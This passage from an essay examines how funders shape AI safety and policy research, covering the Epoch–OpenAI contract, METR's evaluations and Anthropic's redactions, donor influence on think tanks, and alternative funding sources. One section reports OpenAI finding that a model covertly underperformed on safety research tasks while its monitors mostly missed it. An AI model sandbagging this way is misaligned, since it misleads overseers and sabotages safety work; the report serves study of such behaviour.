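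Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 on the forum LessWrong that this had been a mistake. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train models on them, and Epoch held some problems back to check OpenAI's results.

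Six of the mathematicians who had done the work told Carina Hong, a Stanford doctoral student, that they hadn't known OpenAI would have access that its competitors lacked, TechCrunch reported. Most said they weren't sure they would have taken part had they known.

The public version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. It was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI had probably let the earlier model use more computing power, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI had trained on the answers. But if the contract had let Epoch name its funder from the start, readers could have allowed for OpenAI's interest when they first saw the 25% score.

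Epoch's contract kept only the name of its funder, OpenAI, from the public, whereas Betty Dong's contract with a drug company had kept her results from the public. There is no evidence that OpenAI altered a problem or a score. But readers and contributors needed to know who the funder was, and Epoch could have told them if it had refused one clause in the contract.

### What outside evaluators agree to

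Some safety research requires access to a company's models or internal data as well as money. Evaluators need this access to find out whether an unreleased model might deceive its users, or whether a company's safety claims are true. They usually get it by accepting limits on how much time they have, whom they can tell and what they can publish.

Testers can have little time because the company decides when to share a model and when to release it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automated tests can quickly check for known dangers, but testers need time to look for new ones.

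Confidentiality can also keep information from an evaluator's own colleagues. METR sorts the information it holds into six levels to protect company secrets (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces leaks, but it also means fewer colleagues can question the work before it is published.

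The limits on publishing vary more. METR disclosed in August 2025 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report on GPT-5. In METR's early 2026 study of four companies, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

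Anthropic's terms also changed during the year. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback led only to minor changes in wording and method. For METR's larger study, published two weeks later, Anthropic instead had the right to redact non-public information.

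| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Study of four companies, February to March | Withhold non-public evidence | Nothing important to the conclusions, apart from marked exceptions |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment claims, October | Veto or redact the review | No redactions |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

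A company's formal powers are a poor guide to how much it will interfere. Anthropic made almost no changes to the review it could have vetoed, perhaps because that review relied only on the company's own risk report. The study subject to weaker redaction rights drew on far more secret material and had far more of it redacted.

AI companies have little financial influence over METR. It is funded by donations and, according to its fundraising page, *METR*, cannot accept them from employees of the leading AI companies. The companies give it free use of their models. Their influence comes mainly from controlling access, because METR can replace a donor but cannot get Anthropic's internal data from anyone else. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Anthropic still chooses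 its evaluators, and it could refuse individual requests for information during METR's study.

Government evaluators face the same problem. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. The institute's tests are voluntary, so it could not require Anthropic to take part.

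Some evidence suggests that companies tolerate critical evaluators. In May 2026 METR wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk. By August Anthropic had given METR far deeper access than before. This is only one case, and Anthropic may value METR more because METR is critical. Companies might tolerate less criticism from a less well-known evaluator.

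### Anthropic's redactions

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

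In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR reported that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which ones relied on redacted material, but it couldn't show readers that material.

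The redactions matter because the remaining evidence can be interpreted in different ways. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR chose about two, partly because of what it had seen in private, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three. Outsiders who prefer 1.4 cannot check whether the private evidence justifies a different figure.

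Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, according to METR, was that the confidential details could help rival companies speed up their own work. This reason deserves weight because the field worries about companies racing each other. If the missing passages described techniques that make AI research faster, publishing them could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

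Anthropic would give the same reason if it wanted to hide something embarrassing, and it decided what counted as confidential. But METR was able to publish passages that a company mainly trying to avoid embarrassment would have removed, which suggests that protecting its image was not Anthropic's main aim. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that report put the best estimate just under two and added that it might plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa. METR published this difference. It also judged, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

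Competition is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's refusal to show the evidence to a parliament in private. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not provide it, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify (White (2026)). Byrne wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the report, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI (Byrne (2026)).

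METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who used to make AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, explains why this is a serious weakness. Financial auditors can check accounts against settled rules, but there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system. Cotra argues that researchers can't develop standards for this if they have to trust judgments based on evidence they haven't seen.

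### Bad news that companies publish

AI companies also publish findings that make them look bad. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as making AI more capable. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed this, and its researchers did not find the exact cause.

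OpenAI could have kept the finding private, since outsiders would have struggled to discover it. Publishing it gave readers reason to doubt both the model and the systems meant to supervise it. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported slowing some training after their models misbehaved.

Such reports rule out a blanket policy of hiding bad news. But they may be easier to publish than the findings in the earlier disputes, because they describe how a model behaves, and the company can present that as a technical problem it is working on. The disputed work at Google and OpenAI was more often about how the companies' products affect the public, through the laws they might break, the content they promote and the jobs they might replace. This pattern rests on a handful of cases, and OpenAI's economists did not identify a blocked paper, but it suggests that outsiders looking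 for company influence should first examine research on the products' public effects.

Being frank also helps a company recruit, because safety researchers can choose between several employers and many want to work for one that lets them publish. Readers are more likely to believe a company's reassurances if it has admitted problems before. Both motives are strongest for problems the company discovers itself and can explain in its own words, though neither makes a finding less true.

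### How direct is the control?

Suppression is the best-documented of the four effects in AI companies. Reuters saw a draft and the instructions to rewrite it, and METR disclosed Anthropic's redactions in the report itself. The evidence for agenda steering at OpenAI comes mainly from former staff and anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. OpenAI's old exit agreements are a clear cause of self-censorship, but nobody has counted the people who kept quiet because of them. Selection is even harder to study, because people who distrust a company may never apply to work there.

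Company control is also more direct than any documented control by AI safety's philanthropic funders. A foundation that dislikes a grantee's paper can refuse to renew the grant, but it cannot normally edit the paper. A company can edit an employee's paper before anyone outside knows it exists, and an employee who publishes without the company's approval risks her job and possibly a lawsuit.

How often companies use this power is much less clear. People leak documents when something has gone wrong, so the public record contains disputes but almost none of the reviews in which a lawyer removed a trade secret and approved the paper. A company could show how often it intervenes by publishing how many papers it reviewed each year, and how many it delayed, changed or stopped. It could also let staff state in a paper that reviewers had removed something, as METR did with Anthropic. Google's paper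 on recommendation systems included no such notice, and readers learned of the rewriting only because someone showed Reuters the draft.

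## Do donors shape what think tanks say?

Nearly half of people in AI safety work on policy, governance and advocacy. Their employers resemble think tanks, organisations that research public policy and try to influence it. Think tanks typically produce reports, briefings for officials and testimony to Congress, often without peer review. Readers usually have no experiment to repeat, so they couldn't check the data to find out whether a donor's money had changed, for example, a proposal to license AI developers. Washington's think tanks have taken money from governments and companies for decades, and several disputes have made their emails and contracts public.

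### What Norway paid for

Lipton, Williams and Confessore reported in *Foreign Powers Buy Influence at Think Tanks* (The New York Times, 2014) that at least 64 foreign governments, state-controlled bodies or officials had given at least $92 million to 28 major American research groups since 2011. The think tanks kept the terms of their funding agreements private, but the reporters could read Norway's documents because of its unusually broad open-records law.

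Under one agreement, Norway gave the Center for Global Development, which studies how to reduce poverty, about $5 million for work on tropical forests. According to the project documents, the center was to persuade officials to double American spending on forest protection to $500 million a year. *Creating Demand for REDD+*, the record of the grant from Norway's aid agency, Norad, describes the aim as building "a political and technical consensus" for much more spending of this kind. When reporters showed the center's chief operating officer, Todd Moss, emails about how his staff would lobby the White House and Congress for Norway, he said "Yikes" and promised to consult lawyers.

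The Center for Global Development replied in its *CGD Statement on New York Times Story on Think Tank Funding* (2014) that donors had no role in its findings or in its efforts to promote them. The second claim is hard to reconcile with a grant that specified whom to persuade and of what. But the center also pointed out that it had released a tool for tracking forest loss in 2009 and published a book in 2010 arguing that aid should pay for results, the principle behind the forest programme. Norway's grant began in 2013, which suggests that Norway picked a group that already agreed with it and then paid it to campaign.

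Devpolicy, a blog about aid, called the $500 million target "a little fanciful" but saw nothing improper in it, because slower deforestation would benefit the whole world. Some environmentalists argued that protecting forests gave Norway's oil companies more time, a claim Norway's ambassador called ridiculous. Whatever Norway's motive, officials who heard the Center for Global Development's case could look up the grant but not what Norway had asked for in return. The center's *CGD Policy on Research Independence* (2023) later barred staff from lobbying federal officials on a donor's behalf.

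Norway more clearly affected the topics studied at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another large Washington think tank. John Hamre, its president, recalled that he had never heard of the "High North" when Norwegian officials invited him to a presentation on it. Norway soon began paying for a CSIS programme on Arctic policy, and in 2013 the think tank's scholars urged the United States to increase its military presence in the Arctic, as Norway wanted. This looks like agenda steering, because CSIS took up a subject its president barely knew after a donor offered to pay for it. The case is weaker evidence that Norway influenced the recommendation, which the scholars may have reached on their own. Hamre said he never spoke to officials as a donor's representative.

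### Brookings and Qatar

The same investigation found more direct evidence of limits on speech at the Brookings Institution. Qatar, its largest foreign donor, agreed in 2013 to give it $14.8 million over four years, partly to support a Brookings centre in Doha. Saleem Ali, an early visiting fellow there, said he learned during his job interview that he could not criticise the Qatari government in his papers, and called the subject a "no-go zone".

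Brookings cited its strict rules on independence and pointed to reports from the Doha centre that questioned Qatar's education reforms and criticised its role in supporting militants in Syria. James McGann, whose annual ranking of think tanks put Brookings first, objected that Ali had worked in Doha for only three months and could hardly have a sense of the institution, according to JNS. Such a short stay would limit what Ali knew about the centre's usual practice, but he could still remember his own interview. The critical reports make a total ban unlikely, but they came out some years after the centre opened in 2007, so an early restriction may have loosened.

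An unnamed Brookings scholar told Lipton and colleagues that a donor with apparent ties to the Turkish government had suspended its support after another scholar criticised Turkey. "It is the self-censorship that really affects us over time," the first scholar said.

Brookings eventually gave up Qatar's money, a decision its website dates to early 2017 and a statement by Brookings (2022) dated to early 2019. Foreign governments now typically provide less than 5% of its funding, so it can afford to lose any one of them. Its president, the retired general John Allen, resigned in June 2022 during a federal investigation into whether he had illegally lobbied for Qatar (Suderman and Mustian, 2022, *Brookings president resigns amid FBI probe on secret lobbying for Qatar*). The Justice Department dropped the case the following January. Allen's trip to Qatar took place before he became president,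 so the affair is weak evidence about the research.

### Google and New America

The fullest record of a technology company's relationship with a think tank comes from New America, which opened in Washington in 1999. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, gave it about $21 million. Schmidt's current foundation, Schmidt Sciences, funds AI safety.

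Barry Lynn ran New America's Open Markets team, which criticised monopolies. In June 2016 he organised a conference with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker. Days beforehand, New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, emailed him that the think tank was trying to expand its relationship with Google. *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018) quotes her as writing, "Just THINK how you are imperiling funding for others." According to The Intercept (2017), Lynn had already discouraged Warren from giving the speech at New America's own annual conference because it might make senior people uncomfortable.

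In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn's team published a 150-word statement praising the fine, and the statement disappeared from New America's website for a few hours. Two days later, Slaughter told Lynn that his team had to leave. She gave him two months to turn the team into a separate organisation, but dismissed him on 30 August, the day The New York Times reported the dispute.

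Lynn blamed Google. His colleague Sarah Miller said Schmidt had told Slaughter to remove the team or lose his funding, according to Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017). Miller's account was second-hand, based on what Slaughter had supposedly told Lynn. Google denied making any threat and said its funding for 2017 had not changed. In a statement by New America (2017), Slaughter blamed Lynn's "repeated refusal" to meet the think tank's standards of openness and collegiality.

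Slaughter accepted part of the story, though. *How funder pressures can torpedo the credibility of research* (Bruckner, 2017) quotes an essay in which she explained that the statement was posted before she had finished reviewing it, and that she had wanted to warn the funder first, which she considered a minimum courtesy to donors.

Slaughter's emails prove that Google's money affected how she managed Lynn, but not that Google asked her to remove him or that she would have kept him if Google had not been a donor. A consultant hired by the board interviewed nearly 40 people connected with New America and found that most of the employees trusted its independence and did not think funder pressure had caused Lynn's departure. One of them also told him, "We do stifle internal critics: Sometimes we fire them," and people who believed that had a reason to give reassuring answers.

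The formula for the cost of speaking out omits the harm to colleagues that Slaughter described in 2016. A scholar who offends a think tank's donor can cause uninvolved colleagues to lose funding, so her managers have a reason to restrain her even if the donor never complains. This can happen even when the donor provides a small share of revenue. Companies provided only 12% of New America's revenue in 2016, but the think tank was forecasting an $11 million fall in its net assets and could not easily absorb a loss.

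In another case at New America, the chief executive of a battery firm that had not yet given anything raised the idea of a donation with Slaughter and complained about a fellow's reporting on the firm. Slaughter passed the complaints to the fellow's editor and later apologised to him. After the Lynn affair, New America began publishing the amount and purpose of each donation, but it adopted no rule on whether staff should warn donors about work they might dislike.

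### What think tanks disclose

The Quincy Institute, a think tank that opposes what it considers an overly militarised American foreign policy, runs a public database of think tank funding. Its *Big Ideas and Big Money* rated 50 prominent American think tanks on whether they published a donor list, kept it up to date, named large donors and gave amounts. Nine were fully transparent, 23 were partially transparent and 18 revealed almost nothing about their donors. Those 18 supplied 34% of the think tank witnesses who appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee between 2021 and 2024.

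The think tanks received at least $110 million from foreign governments and $34.7 million from large defence companies over five years. These are minimum figures, because many think tanks hid their donors and others gave only ranges, and the Quincy Institute counted the lower end of each range. The institute also gave itself four stars out of five. Its database excludes foundations, individual donors and most industries, so it would miss Coefficient Giving and most of the AI companies.

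Disclosure also has limits as a safeguard. The Center for Global Development had the top rating from Transparify, which rates think tanks on financial transparency, when reporters revealed the terms of its Norwegian grant. New America already named its major donors before it dismissed Lynn. Bruckner, who worked with Transparify, thought the scandal would have been far worse if the Google money had been secret. But donor lists seldom state what a donor expects. They can also expose donors to political retaliation. Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, acknowledges that left-leaning groups fear this.

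### Censorship and filtering

The researchers Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas interviewed grant managers and current and former employees of think tanks that study nuclear weapons, looking for donor influence that disclosure would not reveal. Responsible Statecraft (2023) reports that they found outright censorship, self-censorship and "perspective filtering", in which decisions about funding and hiring keep some views out of the debate. Censorship was rare, although one former employee said a think tank had cancelled a research project at a major funder's request. Interviews can show that donors influence think tanks in these ways, but they can't measure how often it happens.

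Filtering is selection by an institution. Phil Longman, who spent 18 years at New America and left with Lynn, told Cohen that its most original thinkers stopped appearing on the programme at donor events because their ideas were "unfundable", and that people who weren't fundable eventually lost their places. If he was right, who stayed depended partly on donors' tastes, though he had reason to be bitter, and a nonprofit can't employ people whom nobody will fund. Good Ventures' limits on right-of-centre advocacy could filter AI policy in the same way.

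### The AI fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through a fellowship run by the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. According to Fortune (2023), critics feared that the network was drawing Washington's attention to long-term risks at the expense of other problems. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that Open Philanthropy wanted a licensing system for AI, which would favour the few large companies that could comply.

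Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. According to The New American, a conservative magazine, he said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own legal entity. Horizon said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still saw a conflict of interest in fellows working on policies that mattered to their funder.

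Horizon's answer deals with deliberate screening, but selection could happen without it. People who already worry about catastrophic risks from AI are probably more likely to hear about such a fellowship and apply. By paying their salaries, a donor brings its concerns into the debate and gains some influence, even if no fellow ever follows an instruction. Raji's argument doesn't fit the grantees Muehlhauser mentioned well, because most leading companies seemed to oppose the rules those grantees proposed.

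RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, has also taken Open Philanthropy money for AI work. Jason Matheny, who led RAND at the time, had previously served on Horizon's advisory board. The Quincy Institute counted $1.4 billion in federal funding for RAND over five years, so RAND's future is unlikely to depend on a private grant, though a grant could still determine which of its AI projects go ahead.

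AI companies have commercial reasons to fund policy groups, and technology companies did so well before the current boom. According to WGBH (2016), internal documents show that Brookings often assured corporate donors, including Microsoft, of "donation benefits" such as events where their executives could meet government officials. Brookings replied that the reporters had ignored evidence that the projects met its standards of independence (excerpted in Geier 2016). The OpenAI Foundation had not listed its AI grants, so outsiders could learn which policy groups it supported in 2026 only if the groups said so.

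### Pressure in writing, effects in doubt

Donor pressure is easier to document in policy work than in laboratory research, partly because some donors openly pay for influence and put their aims in the contract. Its effect on conclusions is harder to measure. Oostrom could compare trials of the same two drugs with different sponsors, but trials can't determine how much the U.S. government should spend on forests or whether it should license AI developers.

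Policy groups publish often and take positions on specific proposals, so their publications are useful evidence on whether donors influence them. Someone could use Coefficient Giving's grants database to check whether AI policy groups already shared the funder's views on licensing before their first grant, and compare them with groups that never received one.

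## Who would fund AI safety researchers if their present funders did not?

Critics of the pressure philanthropic funders put on AI safety researchers rarely say what they are comparing it with. The researcher who kept quiet about a worthless test for deceptive AI models did so because her funder had paid for it. She had less freedom than she would have had with an ideal funder, who would have renewed her grant whatever she concluded. But her actual alternative might have been funding from an AI company, where she would have been less free because she would have needed approval to publish any criticism. With no funding, she could have written what she liked in the evenings, but she would probably never have run the experiments that made her doubt the test.

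Her complaint is therefore true if the alternative is an ideal funder and false if it is the company.

The most useful comparison depends on the decision. A funder that wants to improve should compare itself with an ideal funder. A researcher deciding whether to accept a grant should compare it with what else she could get. Someone asking whether a grant did any good should compare it with no funding.

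A good objection to comparing funders only with the realistic alternatives is that almost any conduct looks acceptable if the alternatives are bad enough. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could have explained more clearly why it withdrew John Wentworth's grant, and cancellations at the NIH don't make its explanation any better. A dominant funder may also be partly responsible for the lack of alternatives. If Oliver Habryka is right that Open Philanthropy's staff discouraged him from building other grant programmes, the weakness of its rivals can't count in its favour.

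But an ideal funder can be an unfair standard too, since anyone with a limited budget has to leave some good questions unfunded. A fairer standard is the best practice among existing funders. The NIH sends applicants their reviewers' comments and Manifund publishes every proposal, so other funders could do more of both.

A researcher's chance of replacing lost funding also depends on whether she alone loses her funder or everybody does. If Coefficient Giving closed its AI programme, all its grantees would compete at once for the remaining money, of which only about $142 million in 2026 is open to general applications. A single critic whom it dropped would face less competition. The formula for the cost of speaking out concerns a single critic, so r, the share of lost money that others would replace, is higher than it would be in a general collapse.

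### Government money

The US government's main programme for outside AI safety researchers is AI Forge. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed it with the National Science Foundation and the government's AI testing centre. It covers interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping AI systems within set limits) and adversarial robustness (resisting deliberate attacks).

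DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information sent to universities in June, described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more that would last up to a year, with several awards annually. The first cycle had a cap of $1.5 million per project, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the firm that runs the programme's website. Projects receive computing power in addition to this money. Only US universities and military academies may apply, lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and a governing council picks the winners. Each institution may submit one proposal per cycle, so a professor has to beat her own colleagues first and then most of the other universities. Nearly 130 universities responded to DARPA's request.

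The publication terms look good. The work must qualify as fundamental research, which Reagan's 1985 directive protects from secrecy, and teams are expected to share what they build under open-source licences. A professor with this money should be freer to publish than an AI company's staff.

AI companies had more influence over the research questions. DARPA defined the programme's challenges at a workshop with eight leading AI companies and more than fifteen government AI officers. DARPA (2026) described the research as complementing the companies' own work and creating ways for them to invest in it. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes the programme as a way for the companies to "expand national security credibility" and help shape how people will verify future AI systems. DARPA also told universities that it would share their responses with company representatives who joined the programme.

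AI safety researchers already ask many of the resulting questions. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists the second cycle's challenges, which include predicting failures before they happen, controlling AI systems that do research by themselves, and checking scientific results that exceed human expertise. But none of the challenges would suit a professor who wants to study whether companies should build such systems at all, or how the systems affect employment.

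The testing centre's names show how much a government's vocabulary can change. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the president ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". By October the centre was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Some agencies still use "AI", and AI Forge has kept its name.

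The change that worried researchers most came in March 2025, when WIRED reported that NIST had sent new instructions to the institute's partner scientists, in an article reprinted by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*. NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". A month later, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the directive had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. NIST later also removed "safety" from the name of the consortium through which companies and universities advise it, which had grown to about 280 members, according to FedScoop.

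These instructions covered what NIST expected of partners, so they are weaker evidence of pressure than the NIH's refusal to renew grants until researchers reworded them. Part of the change was only in wording. CAISSI still tests models for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and most AI safety researchers would call that safety work. But the new agreement also changed the work itself by dropping the development of tools for tracing where content comes from and labelling synthetic content.

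A researcher who relies on CAISSI has other reasons to worry. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that officials had recently asked it to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, ABC News, 2026). Reuters, relaying a report by The Information, said three of the centre's senior staff were due to move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Critics feared officials would change or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The halt in publishing was not total, since NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft CAISSI guidance about measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous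 things.

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for outside research. According to Manifund, the fund's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropic funders. Putting a government institute between the companies and the researchers should make it harder for one company to punish a critic, but nobody has published how much each backer gave, so outsiders can't tell how badly the fund would suffer if a company left.

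### Company money

The OpenAI Foundation could become the largest of the company-linked funders. Its AI programme, run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, focuses on defences against biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme. By late September it had announced seven commitments worth $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to Inside Philanthropy figures cited by Manifund. Researchers still had no way to apply for safety grants. Critics of OpenAI would also be seeking money from an organisation whose wealth depends on OpenAI's value.

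Smaller company grants come with their own restrictions. Mercor, which runs a platform of expert workers, set aside $5 million in September for safety research in the US and the UK. It pays institutions, so researchers working alone can't apply. Nvidia promised computing power, which it values at $250 million over five years, for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is worth far more a year than most safety funds give, but it only helps people whose questions need a lot of computing, and over time it could draw researchers towards large experiments.

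Companies also set up a joint fund, the AI Safety Fund, through the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body. It started in 2023 with more than $10 million, named its most recent grantees in December 2025, and seems to be winding down. A shared fund protects researchers who criticize a funder better than a gift from one company does, because several companies would have to agree to stop funding them.

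The remaining option is a job at a lab. For a skilled technical researcher, this is the easiest replacement to get, but the company has the right to review what she publishes.

### New philanthropists

Schmidt Sciences made 27 AI safety grants worth $10 million in 2025, mainly to academics. By November 2026 it had closed all three of that year's calls for proposals but named no winners, although two of the decisions were due in the summer. It doesn't accept unsolicited proposals outside its calls.

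Schmidt Sciences is independent of Coefficient Giving, but some of the same people advise several funders. Its safety programme's advisory board includes Ajeya Cotra, who used to make grants at Open Philanthropy, and JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July. Such overlap is normal in a small field and brings experience to new funders, but a researcher's bad reputation at one funder may spread to the next, which would lower r.

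The German investor Jan Beckers is a more independent source of funding. In September 2026 he committed €50 million to a fund that he runs with his sister Lisa, to be spent over three to seven years, which is about €7 million to €17 million a year. The fund supports people in any country and at any stage of their careers. Applicants submit one to three pages and a CV, and the fund aims to give a first answer within 21 days. Earlier grantees of the Beckers' foundation include Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and an organisation that helps AI whistleblowers.

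Anthropic's employees could give much more. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, calculated that the company's seven co-founders would donate about $37.8 billion if they kept their pledge to give away 80% of their wealth, based on the company's $380 billion valuation in February 2026. That is nearly four times Dustin Moskovitz's estimated wealth. Transformer has an interest in the subject because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, hopes to advise new donors.

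Only part of this money will go to AI safety, and some of it may never arrive. Many employees have pledged to give at least 10% of their income, but the pledge isn't legally binding. Many of them favour charities that fight malaria, and others prefer political giving. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who support AI safety regulation.

Anthropic's revised safety policy, published in February, recommends that outside bodies review its safety claims and says these reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, noted that Anthropic's staff "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. That would be a conflict of interest, because an evaluator might then get its budget from people whose shares would lose value if it published a damning report.

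Transformer predicted that the money would favour evaluators, alignment research and moderate governance groups, whose work can make Anthropic look responsible, and that little would go to PauseAI, which wants to halt AI development. Such donors would influence the field by choosing whom to fund, and would never need to threaten anybody. Nonprofits had prepared unevenly for such donations. METR refuses money from AI companies and from the people it deals with on major risk decisions, and said it had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policy on donations from AI company staff.

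### Four researchers

The table applies the formula to four invented researchers, first with their current funder and then with the most likely next one. In the formula, p is the added chance of losing the money and s is the funder's share of a researcher's income. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Researcher | Present funder | Expected loss (p × s × (1 − r)) | Likely next funder | Expected loss (p × s × (1 − r)) |
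|---|---|---|---|---|
| University professor | Coefficient Giving | 5% × 40% × 50% = 1.0% | AI Forge | 10% × 40% × 50% = 2.0% |
| Independent evaluator | Several foundations | 2% × 70% × 50% = 0.7% | AI companies | 10% × 70% × 70% = 4.9% |
| Policy advocate | Coefficient Giving | 5% × 80% × 75% = 3.0% | Anthropic employees | 10% × 80% × 75% = 6.0% |
| Unaffiliated theorist | Coefficient Giving | 5% × 100% × 60% = 3.0% | A job at an AI company | 20% × 100% × 25% = 5.0% |

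Professors would lose the least, because their universities pay their salaries and several funders prefer academics. At the University of Virginia, the Hewlett Foundation is paying $3.4 million for a study of whether AI models' test scores reflect what the models can do in a real biology lab (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*). The company Mace AI is paying for a doctoral student in a safety lab there (UVA School of Data Science, *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*).

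The 10% for AI Forge is a guess based on the NIH, whose recent terminations and suspensions equal about a twelfth of the awards it made in 2024. DARPA is a different agency, and most of the NIH's researchers had said nothing to provoke the cuts, so the true figure could be well below 10% or above it, depending mainly on what she wants to say. If she argues that fears of an AI catastrophe are exaggerated, DARPA has little reason to object, and with p at 1% her expected loss is 0.2%, a fifth of the figure for Coefficient Giving. If she argues that the administration has gutted its own testing centre, p might be 20% and her loss 4%. So her subject determines which funder exposes her to the larger expected loss. An AI Forge award also lasts only a year, so she has to win a new one soon after speaking.

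**The evaluator** is the clearest case for philanthropic funding. Her most important findings are about AI companies, and the evidence suggests that foundations tolerate these. Coefficient Giving was funding Redwood Research when Redwood investigated OpenAI's security breach. Companies may be more tolerant than their interests suggest, since Anthropic gave METR deeper access after METR criticised one of its risk reports. But p for company money would have to fall below about 1.4% before that money put her under less pressure than foundation money does. The table also sets r lower for company money, at 30%, because donors who want independent evaluators may not replace the funding of one that has relied on company grants. The formula leaves out access to unreleased models, which the companies control whoever funds her.

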